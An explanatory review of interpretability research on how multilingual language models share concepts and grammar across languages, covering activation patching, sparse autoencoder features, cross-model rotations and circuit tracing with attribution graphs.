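The order also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues point out that Fierro and others found the concept arriving before the language when multilingual models recall facts. A translation prompt names the output language repeatedly, so the model can pick it up from the format before processing the word to be translated. Across the experiments, the language and the concept reach the last token at different layers, so a patch can change one without changing the other.

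### When sparse features and causal effects disagree

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether a few identifiable features carry the language signals. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The next section covers how researchers train them.

The features did not adequately explain the switch to English. The researchers took the direction separating the average successful state from the average failing one and measured how much of it the 50 top-ranked features could reconstruct. The features reconstructed 80% at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17, so they described the direction worst at the layers where it controlled the output. Doubling the number of features raised the layer-15 figure only to 54%.

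Interventions confirmed the gap. In contrasts where the successful direction led into English, patching whole states put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Switching off features tied to the failing direction, adding features tied to the successful one, or doing both left the share at 0% to 5%, even at four times the normal strength.

Closely related languages showed the reverse. Fifty features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, yet none of the identified features changed the output language. Patching in the full matched state switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without patching. The model's choice between Nynorsk and Swedish evidently doesn't depend on that one vector, and the signal that controls it may be at other tokens.

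A feature can therefore identify a language very cleanly at a position where changing the feature has no effect. This matters for any study that labels a feature "the Swedish feature" based on the text that activates it.

The features did help to check at which layer a sentence's content starts to matter. Qian and Scherrer removed from each donor state the features specific to its sentence. At layer 16 this improved the patch by 4.6 chrF++ points, as expected if only the general English signal matters there. From layer 17 on, it made the patch worse, by 3.6 points at first and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features did more damage, so the effect depended on which features they removed.

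All of this feature work relies on Gemma. Its autoencoders reproduce 90% to 96% of each state, compared with 45% to 73% for Qwen's and 26% to 55% for Llama's, which was too little for the researchers to run the English test there. Even in Gemma, another dictionary might contain the missing English feature, but the patching results do not depend on any dictionary.

### Grammar

A shared concept of "book" is perhaps unsurprising, since every language in these tests has a word for it. Grammar is a harder case because languages differ in what they mark. For example, English verbs change form in the past tense, but Chinese verbs don't. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this difference to ask whether a model builds separate circuitry for each language or uses one circuit with language-specific parts added where needed.

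The researchers wrote the same template in English and Chinese, along the lines of "Now I walk. Yesterday I also …", and tested it in the reverse order too. In the multilingual model Qwen, they traced the attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention step) and feed-forward layers involved, and compared how often each head was active in the two languages. The circuit they describe consists of feed-forward layers, copy heads (such as the third head in layer 21) and past-tense heads (such as the fourth head in layer 19). The English task needs both the verb and its past form, while the Chinese task needs only the verb, so a past-tense head is a natural place to look for a language-specific part. Later researchers cite the study among those that found shared components with some divergence between languages. Because it covers only two languages, it cannot show whether the amount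 of sharing depends on how similar the languages are.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested that with fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It studied subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and embedded questions such as "I know what she saw", where the object has moved to the front of its clause.

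Their method swaps one direction of a state instead of the whole vector. Take "The man near the cabinet", which needs "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which needs "are". Let b be the model's state on the first and s its state on the second, at the same position and layer. The researchers train a unit vector a so that the replacement

b + ((s − b) · a) a

makes the model continue with "are". Only the component along a changes, so if the swap works, that one direction is enough to control number in English. They then apply the same a, with no further training, to Italian sentences and check whether "è" turns into "sono".

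Unlike whole-vector patching, training a direction risks finding one that changes the output without encoding grammar. One control for this keeps the sentences but replaces the answers with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and another applies a direction trained for agreement to a different construction. Neither should work if the directions encode the intended grammar. Across all four models, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to the controls.

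A direction might also transfer because it encodes vocabulary rather than grammar, since the templates use translations of the same words. To check this, the researchers tested the directions for agreement and embedded questions on new answer words, and the directions still broadly worked. They could not run this test for pronoun gender because no suitable alternative words exist across the languages.

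Boguraev and colleagues found that transfer was weaker between languages that differed more in their syntax, as measured from a database of syntactic traits. This held at all nine sentence positions they examined. Language family predicted transfer less well. Languages within the Romance, Slavic and Germanic families tended to group together, but only loosely, and for embedded questions directions transferred no better within a family than outside it. Larger models did not share less between languages than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

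Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more vocabulary and more tokens. The researchers found that all of these measures were correlated, and they had too little data to separate their effects. Shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

In mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data, languages that exported a lot of their mechanisms to other languages also imported a lot. The researchers call these languages hubs. They had expected the languages with the most training text to be the exporters. Instead, the best hubs tended to be the languages most similar on average to all the others, with correlations of 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions. Correlations with the amount of training text were 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. The 0.72, for pronoun gender, is too high to dismiss training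 text as a factor, and each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages. The researchers describe the hub result as suggestive. The evidence for an effect of typological distance is stronger, since the effect appears in every construction and in an analysis that pools all four models.

### Models that never shared any training

The usual explanation for shared structure is joint training, in which one set of parameters has to serve every language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) removes that factor by comparing models that were each trained on a single language. The main models are small, with 125 million parameters and separate vocabularies, and each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text in one of nine languages. English made up at most 0.1% of the sampled lines in the other eight corpora.

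They first gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and tested whether sentences with similar internal states in one model also had similar states in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.78 in the last layer, against 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer lined up. The match rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. For five larger models from different research groups, each with about a billion parameters, it was 0.71, against 0.18 with shuffled sentences.

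Two spaces can have the same layout and still use different coordinates. To convert one to the other, Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation. If the rows of X are the English model's states for a set of sentences and the rows of Y are the French model's states for the translations, they choose the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint lets W rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so the angles between sentence states don't change. About 5,000 translated sentence pairs per language pair were enough to fit and test W. In the last layer, a rotated sentence state's closest match in the other model was its translation 88.7% of the time, averaged over all 36 language pairs, compared with 0.2% without rotation. More flexible maps did worse; one that can also stretch and shift the space scored 81.4%.

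The causal test is a patching experiment between two models. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its state at the country name. The German model reads the German version of the sentence, with a different country. The researchers replace its state at the country name with the rotated English state, from some layer onwards. They patch a run of layers there, as Dumas and colleagues did, because a preliminary patch of a single layer at the last token hardly changed the answer.

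In the German model, patching in the rotated English state succeeded for 85% of 870 pairs of countries. Patching in the model's own state for the other country succeeded for 98%, and patching in random numbers with matching statistics succeeded for about half. The rotated state succeeded less often in the French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, with a low of 66%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the 85% as the share of cases in which the German model's prediction flipped to the English model's answer, but they count a patch as a success if it raises the probability of the donor's capital at all. A rise from 1% to 2% would count even if the German model's top answer stayed the same. Because any increase counts, random numbers score about 50%. The 85% comes from the starting layer that worked best for German. With the start fixed at layer 2, the figure is 79.7%.

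The rotated state also beat random numbers on six other kinds of fact, such as which city a landmark is in (60.7% against 38.9%), though two of the six had only 56 pairs each, too few to be confident. This is good evidence that a rotation fitted on whole sentences can carry some factual content into a separately trained model, but much weaker evidence that it can make that model change its answer.

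Joint training therefore cannot be the only source of shared structure. Texts in English and German describe the same countries, families and weather, so learning to predict either language can lead a model to put related things near each other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the sharing in multilingual models probably comes partly from this convergence and partly from joint training. The unrotated English state did worse than random numbers in the German model, so the two models had similar layouts in incompatible coordinates. In Llama-2, by contrast, Dumas and colleagues could average states from five languages with no conversion. Plausibly, the languages and the world supply much of the layout, and shared parameters put it into one set of coordinates.

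This also weakens an argument for the English pivot. A German model trained on almost no English text still develops states that line up with an English model's, so similarity between a multilingual model's German and English states is not by itself evidence that the model has translated anything.

Separate models also matched more closely for languages with similar syntax. Under one measure, the match was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Syntactic distance was the best single predictor of the match, as it was for the transfer of grammar inside multilingual models. That transfer may therefore depend on language type partly because of the languages themselves, not only because of how a model divides up its parameters.

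Zhou and colleagues fitted rotations and patched states only for well-resourced languages. For Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, they compared layouts with English. The gap between matched and shuffled sentences was 0.39 to 0.58 for these four languages, compared with about 0.6 for French and Chinese. Nobody has yet tested whether a rotated English state would carry a fact into the Swahili model.

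## Features shared across languages in sparse autoencoders

Patching copies a whole state, which holds a concept, an output language and the task format. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide a state into separate features. Researchers can then check which languages each feature is active in, and change the feature to see whether it has the same effect in all of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

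To build an SAE, researchers run a large body of text through a language model and save its states at one layer. They then train a small network to rewrite each state as a combination of features. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns a state h into a list of activations:

a = σ(W·h + b)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state from them:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

The autoencoder learns W, b, c and the d vectors during training. Each d is the direction of one feature, and its activation a measures how strongly that feature is present. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and an activation of zero means the feature is absent.

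The dictionary has far more features than the state has dimensions. For example, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, worked with Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, using SAEs with 131,072 features for vectors of 2,048 numbers. With so many directions available, countless combinations would rebuild the same state, and most of them would be meaningless. Training therefore has to favour combinations with few active features. The original recipe minimises

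‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Training can reduce the second term by shrinking every activation below its proper size, a side effect that later designs avoid. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each token (k = 32 in the Llama dictionary), and a JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. In the dictionaries that Qian and Scherrer used, a few hundred features out of tens of thousands or more were active at a time.

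Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so. Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples for a feature and asked for an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples, half of which activated it. The median accuracy was 75% for whole sentences and 76% for highlighted words, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling 540 features this way cost about $50.

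Such labels are incomplete because they are based on a feature's strongest examples and may not cover weaker ones. In this test, when a feature was predicted to be active based on its label, the prediction was right 85% of the time, but these predictions covered only 64% of the cases where a feature was active. One feature that was active mainly on Turkish text had a label about verb endings in Romance languages, because a few examples from those languages activated it more strongly than any Turkish text did.

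The rebuilt state is never exact. The original is h = ĥ + ε, where ε is the reconstruction error, the part that no combination of the chosen features reproduces. To measure how much this matters, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, replaced h with ĥ in Llama-3-8B and let the model continue. They compared its prediction loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the actual text, with the loss from the original state and the loss from deleting the state altogether:

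loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than deletion scores 0. Their SAE scored 0.93 on English and French, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese, so its features capture less of what the model uses for Chinese than for English or French. Part of a concept may be in the reconstruction error ε, where a search through the features will miss it. SAEs are also designed to find concepts that lie along straight lines, so they may not capture one well if the model stores it in another shape, such as a circle.

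### Shared grammar in Llama and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues asked whether a model has one representation of a grammatical concept such as "plural" or a separate one for each language. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was deliberately trained on 23 languages. They trained an SAE on each model's middle layer, with eight features for every dimension of the state.

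They needed to know which features carry, for example, grammatical gender in Spanish. They took sentences in the same 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the model's middle-layer states. They then looked for the SAE features that influenced the classifier most. Testing each feature with its own patched run would have been slow, so they estimated its effect as

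effect ≈ (slope of the classifier's score with respect to a) × (change in a)

where the change is the difference in the feature's activation between two inputs that differ in the grammatical concept. In practice they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations, which is slower but more accurate.

A few features accounted for most of the effect, so the researchers kept the top 32 for each language and concept. They then measured the overlap between languages by dividing the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in at least one list. The highest overlaps were about 50%, which corresponds to sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One Llama feature, 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Concepts that occur in more languages, such as grammatical number, had more overlap, and the two models gave similar results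 for most concepts.

Brinkmann and colleagues next tested the features by ablation, counting a feature as multilingual if it appeared in the top 32 for at least two languages. When they switched off all the multilingual features in Llama, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%. Switching off only the quarter of them that were shared by the most languages and had the strongest effects lowered it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. The researchers describe the result as near chance, which is a little generous if chance means 50%, as it does for a classifier with two equally common answers. Still, the classifiers clearly depended much more on shared features than on those found in one language.

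Ablation shows what the classifiers use from the model's state, but the model may use something else when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature each for tense, gender and number by inspecting which texts activated it. While the model translated a sentence, they fixed that feature at a multiple of the highest activation they had seen and left the reconstruction error unchanged. If the past-tense feature works in general, a present-tense sentence about Mary sleeping should come out in the past tense in French or German.

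To score the results, the researchers gave the finished translation back to the unmodified model and checked whether the classifier's label had flipped. Each setting had 64 examples. Intervening on one feature was often enough to flip the label, though for some concepts it often was not. The interventions rarely changed the other grammatical concepts. But the researchers had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language, often to values far above any natural activation, and some outputs degenerated into repetition.

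This is good evidence that some grammatical features are active in several languages and also affect what the model writes in them. It covers only three concepts and four languages, three of them similar European languages, so it does not extend to all the shared features counted earlier. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a strong effect on a classifier had no comparable effect on the model's writing, and they suspect that representing a concept and producing it are partly separate.

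The researchers conclude that the model's common language may be concepts rather than English words, though they expect those concepts to be biased towards English. This fits the concept-space account of Wendler, a co-author. The similarity between Llama and Aya also suggests that a model does not need balanced training data to learn shared grammar. However, the researchers trained both SAEs on the same mostly English text, which could make the two models look more alike than they are.

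### Features active in one language

Andrylie and colleagues looked instead for features specific to a single language. They used SAEs trained on the outputs of Llama 3.2 1B's feed-forward layers, where earlier studies had found language-specific neurons. They ran 40,000 to 120,000 tokens of text in each of 15 languages through the model.

Their method, SAE-LAPE, starts with a feature's activation probability. For a language k, this is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, p_k. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to one. The method then computes their entropy:

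LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all 15 scores ln 15, about 2.7. The score ranks features by how language-specific they are, but thresholds determine which ones are selected. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and its activation probability in every other language must be less than half its highest. A "language-specific" feature is therefore concentrated in one language but can also be active in others. For example, a feature active on 12% of French tokens and 5% of Italian ones could still count as French.

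Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle to late layers of the 16-layer model. Another 503 were shared between languages. Those shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine to fifteen were most common in the early to middle layers. This agrees with the three-stage account, in which a model turns the input into a common form and later converts it to the output language. Sharing also came in degrees, with languages from the same family, such as the Romance languages or Russian and Bulgarian, sharing more features.

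Some of the 540 features are language-specific mainly because of what people write about in that language, rather than its grammar. Two Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and one Portuguese feature responds to the word for Brazil. The same concept in an English text might still activate such a feature, and the method would keep the feature as long as this happened rarely.

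Andrylie and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the model, by adding or subtracting a feature's direction at every token:

h_new = h + α · a_max · d

Here a_max is the feature's highest activation in the texts and α sets the strength. Setting α to −0.1 for all the Portuguese features together raised perplexity on Portuguese text by 484 from a starting point of 28, and by no more than 11 on any other language. Perplexity measures prediction error, so the model had become far worse only at Portuguese. The effect was less clear for French. Perplexity rose by 2.5 on French and 4.2 on Turkish, although Turkish started more than three times as high.

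Adding the features instead often made the model write in the target language. Given no prompt, it wrote Python exercises in English by default, but when German features were added, it put German text inside the code. Adding the features more strongly produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent text.

Results were more mixed on XWinograd, a reasoning test that asks a model to choose between two readings of a sentence. Llama 3.2 1B scored 81% on the English questions. Suppressing the Japanese features in every layer cut this to 52%, about the same as suppressing the English features, while suppressing the French features left it unchanged. Suppressing features only in layers 3 to 13 barely changed accuracy.

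Japanese features seem to matter for an English task, but the effect may come from the intervention, which subtracts a fixed vector at every token whether or not the feature is active there. On English text, that pushes the model into states it would rarely reach otherwise, which could damage its answers even if it never uses Japanese features to process English. A fairer test would set the feature to zero only where it is active.

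The researchers also used the features to identify a text's language by counting how often each language's features were active and choosing the language with the highest count. On 15 languages, this method did slightly worse for Llama than fastText, a dedicated text classifier, though the researchers describe the performance as comparable. It did much better than counting language-specific neurons. In Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, overall accuracy looks reasonable, but the method fails almost completely on English.

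| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText | English texts that SAE features recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% | 0% |

Counting active language-specific features could seldom identify English, because English had the fewest of them. In Llama, the count also failed on a German sentence about a Russian chess player, because her name activated the Russian features and the dictionary contained 26 of those but only 13 German ones. Counting active features can identify most languages, but it does not show what the model uses the features for.

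### Twenty-two recurring features and one translation switch

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether features active in several languages have the same function in each. Earlier work had given reason to be cautious about feature labels. Heap and others had shown that automated labelling scores fail to separate trained models from random ones, and Ronge and others had described features that seemed to respond to a meaning but actually responded to particular tokens.

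Nguyen and colleagues built on a study by Wu and others, who had found features in Gemma 2 that seemed to start the process of translating. Amplifying those features improved translations, and switching the features off made translations worse. Wu and others had used only English prompts and source texts, so Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the same features would work without English.

They used a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. They searched in four settings: English to Chinese with an English prompt, Chinese to English with a Chinese prompt, and Chinese to Japanese with a prompt in either Chinese or English. In each setting the search had two steps:

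- They collected features that were active at particular points in the prompt, such as the token just before the source text. A feature had to be active in more than 60% of cases with an average activation above 10, and they kept the 50 strongest at each of three positions.
- They switched each candidate off and recorded how the model's state changed at the last token. They kept the feature only if one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in those changes, meaning that its removal always pushed the state the same way.

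The four settings yielded 42, 53, 83 and 59 features, and 22 appeared in all four. By the usual standards these 22 are strong candidates for shared features, because they recur across prompt languages and translation directions and each has a consistent effect on the model's state.

The researchers then tested how each feature affects translations. On 862 new examples, they either doubled the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt or set it to zero. They scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained to judge translation quality. If a feature triggers translation, then in every language amplifying it should raise the score and setting it to zero should lower the score.

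Only one of the 22 did so, feature 5717 in layer 10, written as (L10, 5717). The table lists it alongside feature 348 in layer 25, which had larger effects but no consistent role.

| Translation (prompt language) | (L10, 5717) doubled | (L10, 5717) off | (L25, 348) doubled | (L25, 348) off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (English) | +4.61 | −5.85 | −1.96 | −8.82 |
| Chinese to English (Chinese) | +2.33 | −0.49 | −19.72 | +2.96 |
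| Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | +5.22 | −3.96 | −4.52 | −8.74 |
| Chinese to Japanese (English) | +3.66 | −4.79 | −8.70 | −12.07 |

Doubling feature (L25, 348) always made translations worse, and removing it made three settings worse and one better. Most of the other features changed the score by less than two points, often in different directions in different settings. They lacked the expected pattern even in the settings where the researchers had found them. Twenty more features, which had passed the search for English to Chinese but not in all four settings, did no better, and the best raised the score by 0.65.

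Nguyen and colleagues then tested feature (L10, 5717) in 23 settings that combined English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling it improved the translation in all 23, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and switching it off worsened the translation in all 23, by 0.49 to 8.93 points. Both effects were largest for English to Russian. The feature also worked without any English. For example, when translating Chinese to Japanese with a Vietnamese prompt, doubling it changed the score by +2.54 points and switching it off changed the score by −2.50.

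The feature seems to affect whether the model starts translating at all, more than which words it chooses. On the English-to-Chinese task, the unmodified model failed to produce a translation 35.6% of the time. Doubling the feature lowered this to 21.9%, and turning it off raised it to 52.9%. In one example with the feature off, the model was given a news passage about strikes in Germany and summarised it in English instead of translating it.

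The researchers also checked whether the feature boosts performance on multilingual text in general. Doubling it hardly changed scores for summarising articles or finding names in sentences, but this check is weak because the model was already very poor at both tasks. Its summaries scored between 0.007 and 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The number of features that appeared in all four settings was again 22, and one of them, (L20, 2456), behaved like a translation switch. Turning it off worsened the score in 22 of 23 settings. Doubling it significantly improved the score in 19 of the 23 according to their table, or 18 according to their text. The gains were smaller than in Gemma 2, probably because Gemma 3 already translated better and less often failed to start translating.

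The Gemma 3 result is less clear-cut than the headline finding of one feature per model. Six of the other 21 features also improved the score when doubled and lowered it when switched off in all four original settings, although the effects were smaller. Another feature, (L12, 273), did not act as a switch, but removing it lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in every setting. Translation apparently depends on it in each of those languages, even though amplifying it doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they can't say whether the weaker ones work together.

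Even so, most features that were active in the same place across languages did not have comparable effects in those languages. A feature could recur simply because every prompt has the same layout of an instruction, a source text, and a space for the answer. It might also carry information that later layers do not use or that another feature duplicates. Similarly, in the patching experiments on Gemma, sparse features that cleanly separated two languages could not change the output language.

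Feature counts therefore deserve less weight. Brinkmann and colleagues' overlap of up to 50% rests on more than shared activity, because they selected features by their influence on a classifier. But this still tests what a classifier can read, and only the translation experiment tested the model's own output. Andrylie and colleagues counted 503 shared features based on activity alone. Their only further evidence is a test in which they changed all the features common to the 15 languages at once. Perplexity rose fairly evenly across the languages whether they added or subtracted the features, which shows a general disturbance but not a shared function.

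### When the dictionary comes from English text

The features an SAE learns depend on the text researchers run through the model during training. Because the number of features is limited, training favors patterns that are common in that text. If Turkish is rare in the data, reconstructing a Turkish-only pattern poorly adds little to the total error, so the SAE may have no feature for that pattern or may merge it with a similar one in another language.

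In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), researchers at Saarland University and other German institutes argue that English-only SAEs represent features shared across languages weakly or lose them. To isolate the effect of training language, they trained pairs of SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs in each pair had the same design and were trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, one on English only and the other on several languages.

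They then used each SAE to control the language of the model's output. For each of 20 languages other than English, they subtracted the average feature activations on text in the other languages from the average on text in that language, and added the difference while the model was translating from English. For Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones on every measure, including translation quality and how often the output was in the intended language. For Llama, the gains were smaller, and control of the output language was only about as good as with the English-only SAEs.

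The comparison supports training SAEs on several languages, but it measures steering, which is only indirect evidence of missing features. The multilingual SAE could also steer differently because it reconstructs the model's states more accurately overall. Either way, a researcher who uses the English SAE sees less of how the model handles other languages.

Andrylie and colleagues found a less obvious distortion in SAEs trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. A likely reason is that the SAEs saw enough English to learn many narrow features, such as one for conversational English and another for formal lists, and most of these are active too rarely to pass the 10% threshold. For a language that the SAEs barely saw, a few broad features may cover almost everything.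 The number of features specific to a language therefore depends on the SAE's training data as well as on the model.

This problem doesn't affect every feature. The Gemma 2 SAEs were also trained mostly on English text, yet feature (L10, 5717) worked across all the language pairs that Nguyen and colleagues tested. But an SAE trained on English may never learn a feature found only in Turkish, while any feature it learns from English that also responds to other languages will count as shared. Such an SAE is therefore likely to make a model look more language-neutral than it is. Repeating Brinkmann and colleagues' measurements with a multilingual SAE would show how much of the overlap between languages remains.

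## Tracing circuits across languages

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one layer, but it does not show how they lead to an answer. Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another, from the prompt to the predicted next word.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLP layers with features that people can interpret. An SAE rebuilds a state from features, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

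a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

and the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

As with an SAE, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features.

Features that write to many layers make the resulting diagram much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features activating other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed this path into features in layer 1.

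Replacing the real MLP outputs with the CLT's estimates gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test cases were ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

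To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a more exact copy of the model. They add the CLT's errors back as uninterpretable "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, though not necessarily through the same computation.

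The attribution graph is a diagram of this copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next words. The direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) measures how much the vectors that s writes point in the direction that t reads, after passing through the residual stream and the fixed attention. Because every step between the two features is now linear, the influences on t add up to its total input, and t is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

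Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature receives 3 units of input from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 1 from an error node, so "Dallas" supplies 60% of its input. If the Texas feature supplies half the input of a "say Austin" feature, the path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

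To score every node this way, the researchers take the absolute size of each influence and scale each node's inputs so that they sum to one. With these shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A prompt of a few words can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then group features with related meanings by hand, because none of the automated methods they tried was good enough. The diagrams in their papers are therefore partly the researchers' own simplifications.

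A graph describes the copy of the model, so the researchers have to test it on the original. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They label and group the features before running such tests, so they cannot adjust the labels and groups to fit the results.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by switching off one feature at a time and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72. Changes made in the copy and the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers.

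Cross-layer features have a drawback here too. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not show. The penalty on active features may encourage such shortcuts, since one feature that writes to ten layers can incur a smaller penalty than ten features in successive layers. A CLT graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which concepts matter than for counting the steps the model takes to connect them.

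### "Small", "petit" and "小"

In the graphs for the three antonym prompts, the task splits into an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. Features for smallness and for antonyms are active in all three prompts, and together they lead to features that promote words for "large". In parallel, other features track the language of the text and influence which word for "large" the model writes. Some of these respond to an opening quotation mark in French or to the start of a document in Chinese.

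Lindsey and colleagues tested the three parts by replacing the features for each one in turn.

| Part | Where the features are | What replaced them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final token, middle layers | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | The token for "small", early layers | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
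| Language | Final token, first few layers | Language features for a different language | The answer in the new language |

The first two swaps test whether shared features have the same effect across languages, which a list of those features cannot show. The researchers took the replacement features from English prompts, and these features also worked in French and Chinese. The third swap's result agrees with the patching experiments on Llama-2.

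For the synonym swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the prompt they came from. The swap began to work at about four times that activation in all three languages. The similar threshold is some evidence of a common mechanism, because features with a weaker connection to Chinese answers should have needed higher activation in Chinese. But activations this high may put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. The swap may need such high activations because the CLT captures only part of the model's representation of "synonym", so the captured part has to make up for the rest.

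The features overlap less across languages than the diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the parts that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Pruning keeps only features with enough influence on the answer, so half of the features active in every language fell below that level in at least one of them. Some may have missed it narrowly and had some effect there anyway. The pattern still resembles the translation experiments on Gemma 2, where most of the recurring features had no consistent effect. Lindsey and colleagues swapped whole groups of features, which may hide such differences between individual features.

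The graphs show no step where the model translates "petit" into English, finds the English opposite and translates it back. This is evidence against a strict English pivot, but it is not decisive, because CLT features tend to collapse chains of steps and could hide a brief conversion in the early layers.

### How many features do translations share?

One question about opposites can't show how common such sharing is. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many subjects and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. They then compared two languages, layer by layer, with the same kind of ratio that Brinkmann and colleagues used:

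overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

Suppose 400 features are active on the English version of a paragraph and 400 on the French version, with 200 in common. The overlap is 200 out of 600 distinct features, or about 0.33, although half of each version's features are shared.

Even unrelated paragraphs share some features, such as those that respond to commas. The researchers therefore computed the same overlap for paragraphs on different subjects in the same two languages, as a baseline. Only the overlap between translations in excess of this baseline is evidence that the model represents their content in a common form.

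Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, which matches the three-stage account. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, and the gain was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, whose languages do not share an alphabet.

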